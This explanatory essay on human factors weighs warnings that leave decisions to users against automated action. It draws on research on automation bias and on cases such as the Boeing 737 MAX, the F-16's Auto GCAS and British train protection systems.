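# Whether warnings that leave decisions to users make automated systems safer

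## What it means to warn a user and leave the decision to them

An automated warning system detects a danger and alerts a person, who then decides what to do. Cockpit alarms work this way, as do the messages that prescribing software shows a doctor about drugs that interact and the page a web browser shows before opening a suspicious site. The alternative is a system that responds to the danger automatically, as some trains do when they brake after passing a red signal. Designers can also combine the two approaches. Engineers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have considered this choice for half a century. Whether leaving the decision to the user makes a system safer depends on how well the machine detects danger, what people do with its warnings and, more than people usually admit, what the system is compared with.

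### From no aid to automatic braking

A driver who is looking at the dashboard may not notice that the vehicle ahead has stopped. A car with a forward radar can sound a tone when the gap is shrinking too fast. The tone is a warning, which is a signal that alerts a person to a danger and leaves the response to that person. The car might also give advice, such as a spoken "brake", or offer to brake and wait for the driver to press a button. Alternatively, it might announce that it is about to brake and allow the driver a moment to cancel, or brake without asking. These last two options are automated action, meaning a response that the system carries out itself unless a person stops it.

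| Design | What the car does | If the driver does nothing | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | No braking | 1 |
| Warning | Sounds a tone | No braking | None of its own |
| Advice | Says "brake" | No braking | 2 to 4 |
| Action after consent | Offers to brake and waits | No braking | 5 |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces braking, allows a moment to cancel | Braking | 6 |
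| Action without asking | Brakes at once | Braking | 7 to 10 |

The scale in the last column comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels of automation run from a person who does the whole job to a computer that does the whole job and need not tell anyone. For safety the important boundary lies between consent and veto, because there the result of doing nothing changes. A distracted driver gets no help from a car that waits for approval. (In this case consent is a poor design anyway, since a driver with time to press the button has time to press the brake.)

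The scale describes who chooses an action and who carries it out, so a plain tone, which proposes no action, has no level on it. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions that can each be automated to a different degree, namely gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the car, the radar measures the gap, a computer works out the time to collision, someone decides to brake and someone brakes. A warning system automates the gathering and the analysis and leaves the rest to the driver. Separating the functions also shows that automation can increase without reducing human control, contrary to the impression the single scale gives. A better radar, for example, automates more of the gathering but leaves the driver with the same control.

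Decision authority is the power to determine what happens when a person's choice conflicts with the machine's, and whichever of them acts does not necessarily have it. A car may brake without the driver's approval but release the brakes if the driver presses the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator is then an override, a person's decision to dismiss a warning or cancel an automated action. Some systems do not allow overrides. An alcohol interlock, which keeps the engine from starting after a failed breath test, is a hard stop, a block that the user cannot dismiss or can pass only by a separate procedure. Even when a driver has decision authority, it can be of little practical use if the driver has only half a second to act.

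### When the machine is wrong

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning or automated action when there is no danger, such as a tone for a car parked on the outside of a bend. A miss is a real danger that the system does not detect, or that nobody acts on. Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the detection threshold, since a more sensitive setting catches more stopped vehicles but also causes more false alarms. The share of warnings that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among the situations the system monitors. When the base rate is low, even a good detector can have a low positive predictive value. People who receive many warnings, most of them needless, tend to pay less attention to all of them, which is known as alarm fatigue.

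Users can respond to a warning system with compliance, which is acting when it gives a warning, and with reliance, which is taking no precaution because it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and built a general analysis on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In principle, the two responses should depend on different facts. A driver needs to know how often warning tones are right to decide whether to brake at one, and how often silence is right to decide whether it is safe to look away.

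A driver can stop trusting a car's warnings but still trust the absence of a warning, or the reverse. If the car beeps at every bend, the driver may stop braking for the tone but still assume the road is clear when there is no tone. If the car once failed to warn of a hazard, the driver may brake at every tone but no longer assume that silence means the road is clear.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate in an experiment with 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which they had to work out with some mental arithmetic. One group worked unaided, and another had a voice alert that was always correct. The third group's alert missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The fourth group's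 alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one.

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alert missed some failures responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alert, but their tracking suffered because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the alert prone to false alarms kept checking the gauge when the alert was silent, even though it caught every failure. They took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for students with no aid. The experiment therefore shows that reliance can fall on its own, but does not show this for compliance. Each group had about eight students, and the imperfect alerts were wrong on 40% of trials.

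Too much trust also does harm. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't detect it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of the report's studies, 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. On six events the aid stayed silent, and aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students had been told that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was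 not, but they still followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six.

### The steps between a warning and an averted harm

Even a correct warning prevents nothing unless the user acts on it. The usual account of how a warning leads to action comes from research on product labels and safety signs. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, trace a warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation to behaviour, and note that the process can stop at any stage. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide attention into switching to the warning and staying with it, and add the influence of surroundings such as poor lighting or other people. In similar work on disasters, *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) say people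 must receive, attend to and understand a warning before they can process it further.

When a user has limited time to respond to a warning, they have to notice it, understand it, believe it, decide on the right response and act in time.

A well-placed warning can get almost everyone's attention. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) cites an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with. It is harder to ensure that people understand a warning. The American standard for safety symbols described in the paper requires 85% of the public to understand a symbol, and the international one 67%, so as many as a third of people may not understand an approved symbol. Drivers also have to learn what a warning tone means, which they don't have to do for a spoken word. Whether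 people believe a warning depends partly on the system's record, and false alarms make them less likely to believe it.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, an effective written warning has a signal word to attract attention, identifies the hazard, explains the consequences and tells the reader how to avoid them. A collision tone only attracts attention. The driver must look up, work out the rest and decide whether to brake or swerve.

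A driver has much less time to act on a car's warning than a person reading a label does. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning tone. The car travels about 38 metres before the driver brakes and another 39 metres while stopping, for a total of 77 metres. If the radar detects a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead, the car will still hit it at nearly 60 km/h, even if the driver responds correctly. If the car braked automatically as soon as the radar detected the vehicle, it would stop with about 20 metres to spare.

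An invented example shows how the steps combine. Let each of the five succeed 90% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The share of correct warnings that lead to the right act in time is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. Every step looks respectable and the chain fails two times in five. Perfecting one step, say with a tone that nobody can fail to notice, raises the total only to 66%. To get 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. And the calculation starts from a warning that has been given: if the radar detects only 90% of stopped vehicles, the right act follows in 53% of real dangers.

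### Safer than what?

The 59% is also not the share of crashes that the warning prevents, because some of those drivers would have looked up and braked anyway. The warning's benefit depends on what the car would otherwise have had. A warning may be safer than no aid, it may be safer than automated action, or it may add safety to a car that already brakes automatically.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment in which the first two questions have opposite answers. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and judged whether a 3 was present, as if screening luggage. In some blocks a red or green cue told them beforehand what an automated detector had concluded. Performance was measured by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling targets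 from non-targets. In the groups with the more accurate cues, students scored 0.88 and 1.18 in the two blocks without cues, and 2.05 and 2.39 in the two blocks with them. Anyone who had ignored the picture and obeyed the cue would have scored 3.03. Advising students was therefore much better than giving them no aid, but worse than letting the machine decide. With less accurate cues, students ended up doing about as well without them (1.41) as with them (1.46), while the cue alone would have scored 1.93. These figures do not carry over to cars, because half the images contained a target and both kinds of error counted equally, neither of which is true on a road.

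An aid that is safer than no aid overall can still make users worse at handling some events. In Skitka's flight study, students with the aid got 88.67 of 100 events right and students without it got 83.68, but the aided students did far worse on the six events the aid failed to announce. If those six are the ones that kill people, the average is the wrong measure. A designer also can't assume that an aid at least does no harm. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many applications of decision support.

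Suppose that on 100 occasions a driver is closing on a stopped vehicle and has not seen it. With no aid, 50 of these end in a crash, compared with 20 with a warning and 10 with automatic braking. The warning is much safer than no aid, but it leaves twice as many crashes as automatic braking. The ranking of the two systems could still reverse, because the 10 excludes any crashes that automatic braking causes. A false warning startles the driver, while a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

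A manufacturer can't tell from these figures whether to add the tone to a car that already brakes for itself. If the 10 remaining crashes happen because the radar never detected the vehicle, a tone that relies on the same radar won't sound either, and there will still be 10 crashes. If they happen because the road is wet and the brakes come on too late, an earlier tone might prevent several of them. Drivers might also come to rely on the tone and look away more often. The car would then meet more than 100 such occasions, and a count of crashes per occasion would not reflect the increase.

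## The case for leaving the decision with the user

Much of the case for leaving decisions with the user comes from aviation. By the end of the 1980s, an airliner's computers could do nearly everything a routine flight required, and manufacturers had to decide how much authority to give them. Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who had worked with pilots and air traffic controllers for 35 years, proposed an answer he called human-centred automation.

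Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, starts from the rule that the pilot bears final responsibility for the safety of the flight. The pilot must therefore be in command, which requires taking an active part in the flight and knowing what the aircraft is doing. Since automation can fail, pilots must also be able to monitor it, and they can recognise a failure only if the automation normally behaves predictably.

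Billings objected to automation that pilots could not overrule, not to automation itself. He wanted machines to monitor pilots as well, because pilots make mistakes, and he accepted that automation must do tasks too urgent for people to do well. He argued that when an aircraft nears a safe limit, the system should warn the pilot early enough to make a correction. It should never be able to make a difficult situation worse, and it should not stop a pilot from exceeding normal limits in an emergency unless the designer has compelling reasons.

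David Woods of Ohio State University reached similar conclusions by studying how crews used the new cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described systems that were powerful, sometimes silent and hard to direct in a hurry. An aircraft might fly past the altitude where the crew expected it to level off, and the crew would discover the misunderstanding only from the aircraft's movement.

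Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. An autopilot may hold an aircraft steady while ice builds up on a wing. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its control, the crew has to take over late and unprepared. Billings describes a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco whose crew did not notice that the autopilot was working at its limits after an engine failure.

Woods and Sarter blamed such events on poor coordination between people and machines, rather than on the usual explanations of human error or too much automation. They had little faith in simple alarms, which often sound too early or too late. They also criticised designs in which the machine does everything until a person takes over, because by then the problem is at its worst. Their work supports keeping users informed and in control throughout, which takes much more design work than adding a warning.

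### What the user may know

A person may have information that the system lacks. Billings gives the example of an engine controller that cut an engine to idle whenever it detected that the engine was running too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. A pilot whose other engines have failed may well prefer to keep the last one running, even if that damages it.

He also cites a pilot who banked a wide-body airliner 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several aircraft whose pilots exceeded the legal limits on structural load. Nearly all of the aircraft that exceeded the limits recovered, though with damage, and a strict automatic limit would have prevented those manoeuvres. But these are selected cases, and they do not show how often the same limit would have saved an aircraft from a pilot's mistake.

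Billings also made the broader claim that people reason better than computers about events nobody foresaw. That was a fair judgement in 1991 but is a much weaker one now. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes a test in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic within a few seconds. People working alone made errors in about 15% of cases when they had six or eight seconds and 20% when they had five. AI working alone did better, although the task gave people little chance to use outside knowledge. The narrower argument still holds, because even a very capable computer cannot take account of a fact that nobody has given it and its sensors do not measure.

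### What a false alarm costs

When a system is wrong, a warning usually does less harm than an action. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warning the driver with braking automatically when a car judges the traffic ahead to be dangerous and finds that the driver is not braking. If both designs use the same detector, they give false alarms equally often, but false braking is more harmful because the car may be hit from behind. When the danger is real, automatic braking has the advantage because some drivers do not respond to a warning.

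Whether a warning is safer than automatic braking depends heavily on how often the detector is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the detector is right in only one of 50 activations, that braking would always prevent the crash, and that a warning would prevent it 60% of the time. Over 50 activations, automatic braking prevents 0.4 more crashes than the warning does, but it also brakes unnecessarily 49 times. If more than about one in 120 of those false brakings causes an equally bad crash, the warning is safer. If the detector were right half the time, more than 40% of false brakings would have to cause such a crash for the warning to be safer.

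Regulators have investigated false braking in several makes of car. In April 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, widened its investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords to about 3 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to false braking. Honda said some customers may not have understood the braking system, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. For a further 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports, with three crashes, eight injuries and no deaths.

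In July 2026, NHTSA closed the best-known investigation of unexpected braking, which covered 695,000 Teslas, because it had seen little hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in 2026. The cars in these incidents slowed by 10 to 20 mph while using cruise control or Tesla's driving software, so the figures don't cover emergency braking.

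The Honda reports include about one crash for every 64,000 CR-Vs and Accords over several years of driving, and one for every 61 complaints. The second rate would be high enough to favour the warning in the first version of the example. But drivers are far more likely to report false braking that caused a crash than false braking that only alarmed them, so the true rate of crashes per false braking incident must be lower, and some of the crashes may have had other causes. The reports also leave out the crashes that the same brakes prevented. They show that false braking injures people, but not that a warning would have been safer.

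### Responsibility and accepted risk

Billings thought that anyone given responsibility must also be given authority. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls him saying that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority."

The principle that authority and responsibility should go together is a good one, but a legislature could satisfy it by giving authority to the machine and responsibility to the manufacturer. Söffker and Shyshova point out that people design and train automated systems, so an automated decision has human authors too. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame a person who had authority but almost no time to use it.

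People may also want to accept some risks for themselves. Söffker and Shyshova include freedom of decision among the usual reasons for giving a human the last word. *Designing Human-Centered Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2000) applies this idea to a system that keeps cars from drifting out of their lane. At each moment, the system estimates how long the car will take to leave the lane if the driver does not move the wheel. It uses this estimate to calculate the expected gain in safety from stepping in and the expected downside for the driver in comfort, attention and independence. It steps in only if the gain is large enough to justify the downside, so the driver stays in control by default. Warnings have to pass the same test, since they interrupt the driver too.

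The strength of this argument depends on who bears the risk. It is strong when a person who ignores a browser warning endangers only their own files. It is much weaker for a driver, who also endangers other people, and it barely applies to a pilot, who cannot accept a risk on behalf of the passengers. The case for leaving the decision with the pilot has to rest on the pilot's knowledge and on the harm an automated system can do by acting when it shouldn't.

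### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both grounds came up in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the measured angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

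MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). Pilots could stop or reverse its commands with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use a different pair of switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

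The US National Transportation Safety Board described three flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook for the whole flight, which is a warning that the aircraft is close to stalling, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected this, but it happened several more times before the captain cut off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

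The aircraft next flew on 29 October, with the same fault and a different crew. These pilots also corrected the first commands. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

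On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, but five seconds later MCAS acted again. The recorded data suggest that the crew then cut off the stabiliser motor, as the US regulator, the FAA, had instructed after the first crash. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The hand wheel is very hard to turn at high speed. About half a minute before impact they appear to have switched the motor back on and briefly used it twice to raise the nose. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

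On each flight the faulty sensor caused both a false warning and a false action, so the two can be roughly compared. The false action was more dangerous because it could destroy the aircraft. A crew could still fly with the false warning, as the first crew did when they stopped the action and went on to land with the column still shaking. Formal authority to decide did little for the other two crews, because each correction they made with the ordinary switches lasted only five seconds. The design was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators also found faults in training and maintenance, and listed nine contributing factors in all (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

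### What Boeing expected of the pilots

The accidents are also evidence against relying on people to respond. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". In doing so, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement at once, correct it with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

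Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test left out the shaking column and the speed and altitude alerts that the real crews faced at the same time. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none of their responses, including that of the crew that landed, matched Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault can set off, and that the FAA require systems that show pilots what to do first. In a press statement, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

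Warnings can cause this kind of confusion even when the system takes no false action. The NTSB compared the MAX crews with the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators had concluded that a series of failure messages did not help those pilots work out that their airspeed probes were blocked or which procedure to use.

Someone who shares Billings's view can answer that the automation created the emergency the MAX crews faced and kept renewing it, and that the Lion Air pilots did not even know MCAS existed. A crew warned about a mountain still has an aircraft that responds to their controls. This distinction is fair, but it does not justify assuming that pilots will diagnose a fault within seconds. The first Lion Air crew showed that a person can be a valuable check on faulty automation, but a design that becomes deadly whenever that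 check is slow is unsafe, no matter who has the authority.

### Warnings of approaching ground

The best evidence that warnings improve outcomes concerns controlled flight into terrain, a type of crash in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. Airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975, and the US Congress made them compulsory. The systems alert the crew that the ground is too close and leave the pilots to avoid it.

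According to Billings, crashes of this kind then fell sharply, and the warnings prevented most of them in the countries that required the system. He also mentions some evidence that near misses had replaced crashes, with aircraft still heading towards the ground but escaping in time. This makes it more likely that the warnings caused the fall, because better navigation would have reduced near misses as well, whereas a warning takes effect only after the aircraft is in danger. However, improved landing aids, ground radar and training may explain part of the fall, and comparing the years before and after 1975 cannot separate their effects from those of the warnings.

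Early terrain warning systems gave so many false alarms that some pilots distrusted genuine warnings, with what Billings calls tragic results. In other respects, terrain warnings suit human users unusually well, because the right response is nearly always to climb, crews can practise it, and climbing for a false alarm seldom does any harm.

Warnings about an aircraft's take-off settings have a worse record. Airlines meant them as a backup in case the crew missed a checklist step. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the warning did not work, and the crews had apparently not made the checks themselves. Billings suspected that years of dependable warnings had led pilots to treat the backup as the main safeguard. Such reliance can offset part of a warning's benefit.

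The fall in terrain crashes is good evidence that a warning can be much safer than no warning, but it does not show that pilots do better than a system that pulls the aircraft up by itself, which some fighter aircraft now have.

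## The case for automated action over warnings

Safety engineers usually treat warnings as a last resort. Their rule is to remove a hazard if they can, guard people against what they cannot remove, and warn only about the danger that is left.

*Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard ISO 12100, turns this rule into three steps, which the designer takes in order. The first is inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard. The second is safeguarding, with physical guards and devices that stop the machine. The last is information for use, which includes signs, signals, warning devices and the instruction handbook. The designer also has to check whether each measure has reduced the risk as intended and whether it has created any new hazard.

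The designer of a press that could crush an operator's hand might make the opening too narrow for a hand to enter. If the job needs a wide opening, a light beam across it can stop the press whenever a hand breaks the beam, or an interlock can keep the press from running until someone closes a guard. The beam is automated action and the interlock is a hard stop. The standard ranks a sign telling the operator to keep clear below all three measures. By the same logic, automatic emergency braking in a car counts as a safeguard, and a collision warning tone only as information for use.

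The standard is based on the premise that a hazard will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody takes protective measures, and that measures in the design usually work better than measures that users have to carry out. Unlike a sign, which protects nobody until the operator obeys it, the light beam works just as well when the operator is tired or in a hurry. Designers must also allow for misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as some workers reaching past the sign. Makers of machinery sold in Europe must by law follow a similar order of priority, as the European Commission explains in its guide to the rules.

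The standard's order does not place every automatic response above every warning. A safeguard fails the standard's own check if it creates a serious new hazard, and the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX would have failed it. The order also suits machines like presses, which rarely hurt anyone once the power is off, better than aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

### How much an alarm counts for in a chemical plant

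Engineers in the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, quantify the difference between alarms and automatic shutdowns. They estimate how often something will go wrong, such as a tank overfilling, and then divide that frequency by a factor for each layer of protection. By convention, the factor for an alarm and the operator's response together is at most 10. The factor for an automatic shutdown depends on how reliably the equipment works. The industry's standard, IEC 61511, defines safety integrity levels for shutdown systems, with a factor of 10 to 100 at level 1 and 1,000 to 10,000 at level 3.

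Suppose a tank with no protection would overflow once in ten years. An analyst would expect it to overflow once in 100 years with an alarm, and once in 10,000 to 100,000 years with a level 3 shutdown.

Even the factor of 10 is hard to achieve, because the operator has to respond correctly nine times out of ten. Analysts therefore give full credit only if the operator has enough time and a clear procedure, and if the fault that caused the danger could not also have disabled the alarm.

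These factors are planning rules, not measurements of how operators behave. A system also gets no credit just for being automated. A level 1 shutdown may count for little more than a good alarm, and a plant usually needs duplicate sensors and valves, as well as regular testing, to reach the higher levels.

### The F-16

Fighter pilots have flown with both warnings and automatic collision avoidance. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine, and engineers first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Amy Burns managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the automatic system. She told the magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour.

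Burns said a warning cannot save a pilot who is unconscious or otherwise unable to recover the aircraft. Burns also said warning systems tended to sound too early, which annoyed pilots so much that they ignored the warnings or switched them off.

Accident records support the first reason. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a review of crashes begun in 2003 by Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel, pilot and physician. An earlier analysis had counted accidents but not flying hours, so Mapes added the hours to calculate accident rates. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

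The system that followed, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), uses a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off. The computer finds the aircraft's position by GPS and inertial navigation and identifies the highest ground ahead. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. If that path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

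The designers had to decide how long the computer should wait before acting. In test flights, pilots dived at the ground at many different angles and did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds of remaining reaction time. The team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained, which is too little time for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for a computer.

The automatic system has an important advantage because it can wait longer than a warning can. A warning must give the pilot time to notice it and respond. If that takes two seconds, the warning must sound with at least two seconds left, when a pilot attacking a ground target may be flying exactly as intended. The computer can wait until hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that warning a driver and braking automatically would produce false alarms equally often, but on the F-16 the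 automatic system can give fewer because it acts later, when there is less doubt about whether the pilot means to be diving.

According to Shapiro, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. In one later case, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not act on the warnings. The system then rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb.

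By December 2026, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining years of service. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

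Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and each save involves a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. That judgement is easy in the case of the unconscious student but harder for the first pilot on the list, who was awake and pulled 7 g to help with the recovery. A better test would be the rate of ground crashes before and after 2014. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, said the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16s that first received it. If so, the contrast with the six warning systems is striking, but the evidence for both sides of the comparison comes from statements by AFRL, which developed the new system.

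### The Automatic Warning System on British trains

In 1952, a train passed a red signal at Harrow and Wealdstone, and the resulting crash killed 112 people. British Rail then decided to install the Automatic Warning System (AWS) across the country. The work took nearly fifty years, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer.

RAIB's *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss at Didcot North junction* (2008), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, explains how the Automatic Warning System (AWS) works. As a train approaches a signal, it passes over magnets in the track. If the signal is green, a bell sounds in the cab. If it is yellow, double yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the driver has two or three seconds to press a button. If the driver does nothing, the emergency brakes stop the train. Pressing the button cancels the braking and displays a black and yellow disc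 as a reminder.

AWS is technically an automated action that the driver can veto, but the driver only has to press a button once, and after that the system is only a warning. It would stop a train whose driver had collapsed, but not one whose driver pressed the button and carried on past a red signal.

The designers had not expected drivers to cancel warnings automatically. McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers for *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 said they had done so at least once, though most of these had done it only a few times. The researchers also obtained data from a train's recorder. On seven of the 11 occasions when the horn sounded, the driver was already pressing the button before it started, apparently after seeing the magnet ahead. This sample is tiny, but it fits what the drivers said in the survey.

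Pressing the button had become a habit partly because the horn often required no other action. It sounded for yellow signals as well as red ones, and the railway later used it for speed restrictions too. On five of the 11 occasions, the driver accelerated while cancelling the horn or just afterwards. Accelerating then is usually proper, but a driver who has learned to cancel and carry on may do the same at a signal that requires braking. McLeod and colleagues cite the 1996 crash at Watford Junction, where the driver acknowledged two warnings but did not brake for the red signal that followed.

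None of this makes AWS worse than having no warning. Drivers in the survey thought well of it, and said the railway would be less safe if AWS gave warnings for signals but not for speed restrictions.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

At Southall in 1997, an express passed a red signal with its Automatic Warning System switched off, and seven people died in the collision. It shows that if staff can switch off a protective system, it may be off when a train needs it. The crash is not evidence that drivers disregard warnings, because no horn sounded for the driver to cancel.

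Two years later, on 5 October 1999, a commuter train from Paddington passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an incoming express head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 500, according to *Taking control*, Wilson's article for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board. The driver had worked his first solo shift only 13 days earlier. His trainer had told him that the signals around Paddington were difficult, but later told the public inquiry that teaching routes was not his job. The training was clearly inadequate, but even a well-trained driver can misread a signal, and AWS could not stop a train once its driver had pressed the button.

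Railway engineers were already working on a system that could brake trains automatically, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It has two kinds of track sensor. One sits at the signal and applies the emergency brakes if a train passes over it while the signal is red. The other sits some distance before the signal and catches trains that are approaching a red light too fast to stop. This second kind consists of two loops of wire between the rails. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. At one signal near Didcot, the loops were 18.4 metres apart and the sensor would stop a passenger train doing more than 41.5 mph, which implies a timer of about one second.

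Regulations made in 1999 required the railway to install TPWS, and the work was finished by 2003. Between March 2001 and September 2006, the estimated risk from trains passing red signals fell by about 80%. Rail Engineer attributes this to TPWS and other industry improvements. By March 2013 the risk had fallen again, to about 60% of the 2006 figure, which would leave it at roughly 12% of its 2001 level.

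TPWS probably accounts for much of the first fall, since it addressed the weakness in AWS. The figures cannot show how much, because the railway also changed its signal-placement rules after Ladbroke Grove and has made driver training more structured. They also measure risk, which combines the chance of a crash with its likely severity. TPWS is mainly meant to stop a train before it hits something, and does little to stop drivers from passing red signals.

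### A near miss at Didcot

On 22 August 2007, automatic braking on a high-speed train from London to Worcester worked correctly but came too late. As the train neared Didcot, the warning horn sounded twice within six seconds, first for a speed restriction on a different route and then for a yellow signal. The driver cancelled both warnings immediately and kept the power on. According to RAIB, he probably expected the yellow signal to clear. It stayed yellow because the next signal was red to protect another passenger train due to cross the junction.

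The train reached the TPWS speed sensor, 275 metres before the red signal, at 67 mph. The emergency brakes came on, but the train passed the signal at 53 mph and was still doing 23 mph when it reached the point where it could have hit the other train. That train had cleared the point 13 seconds earlier.

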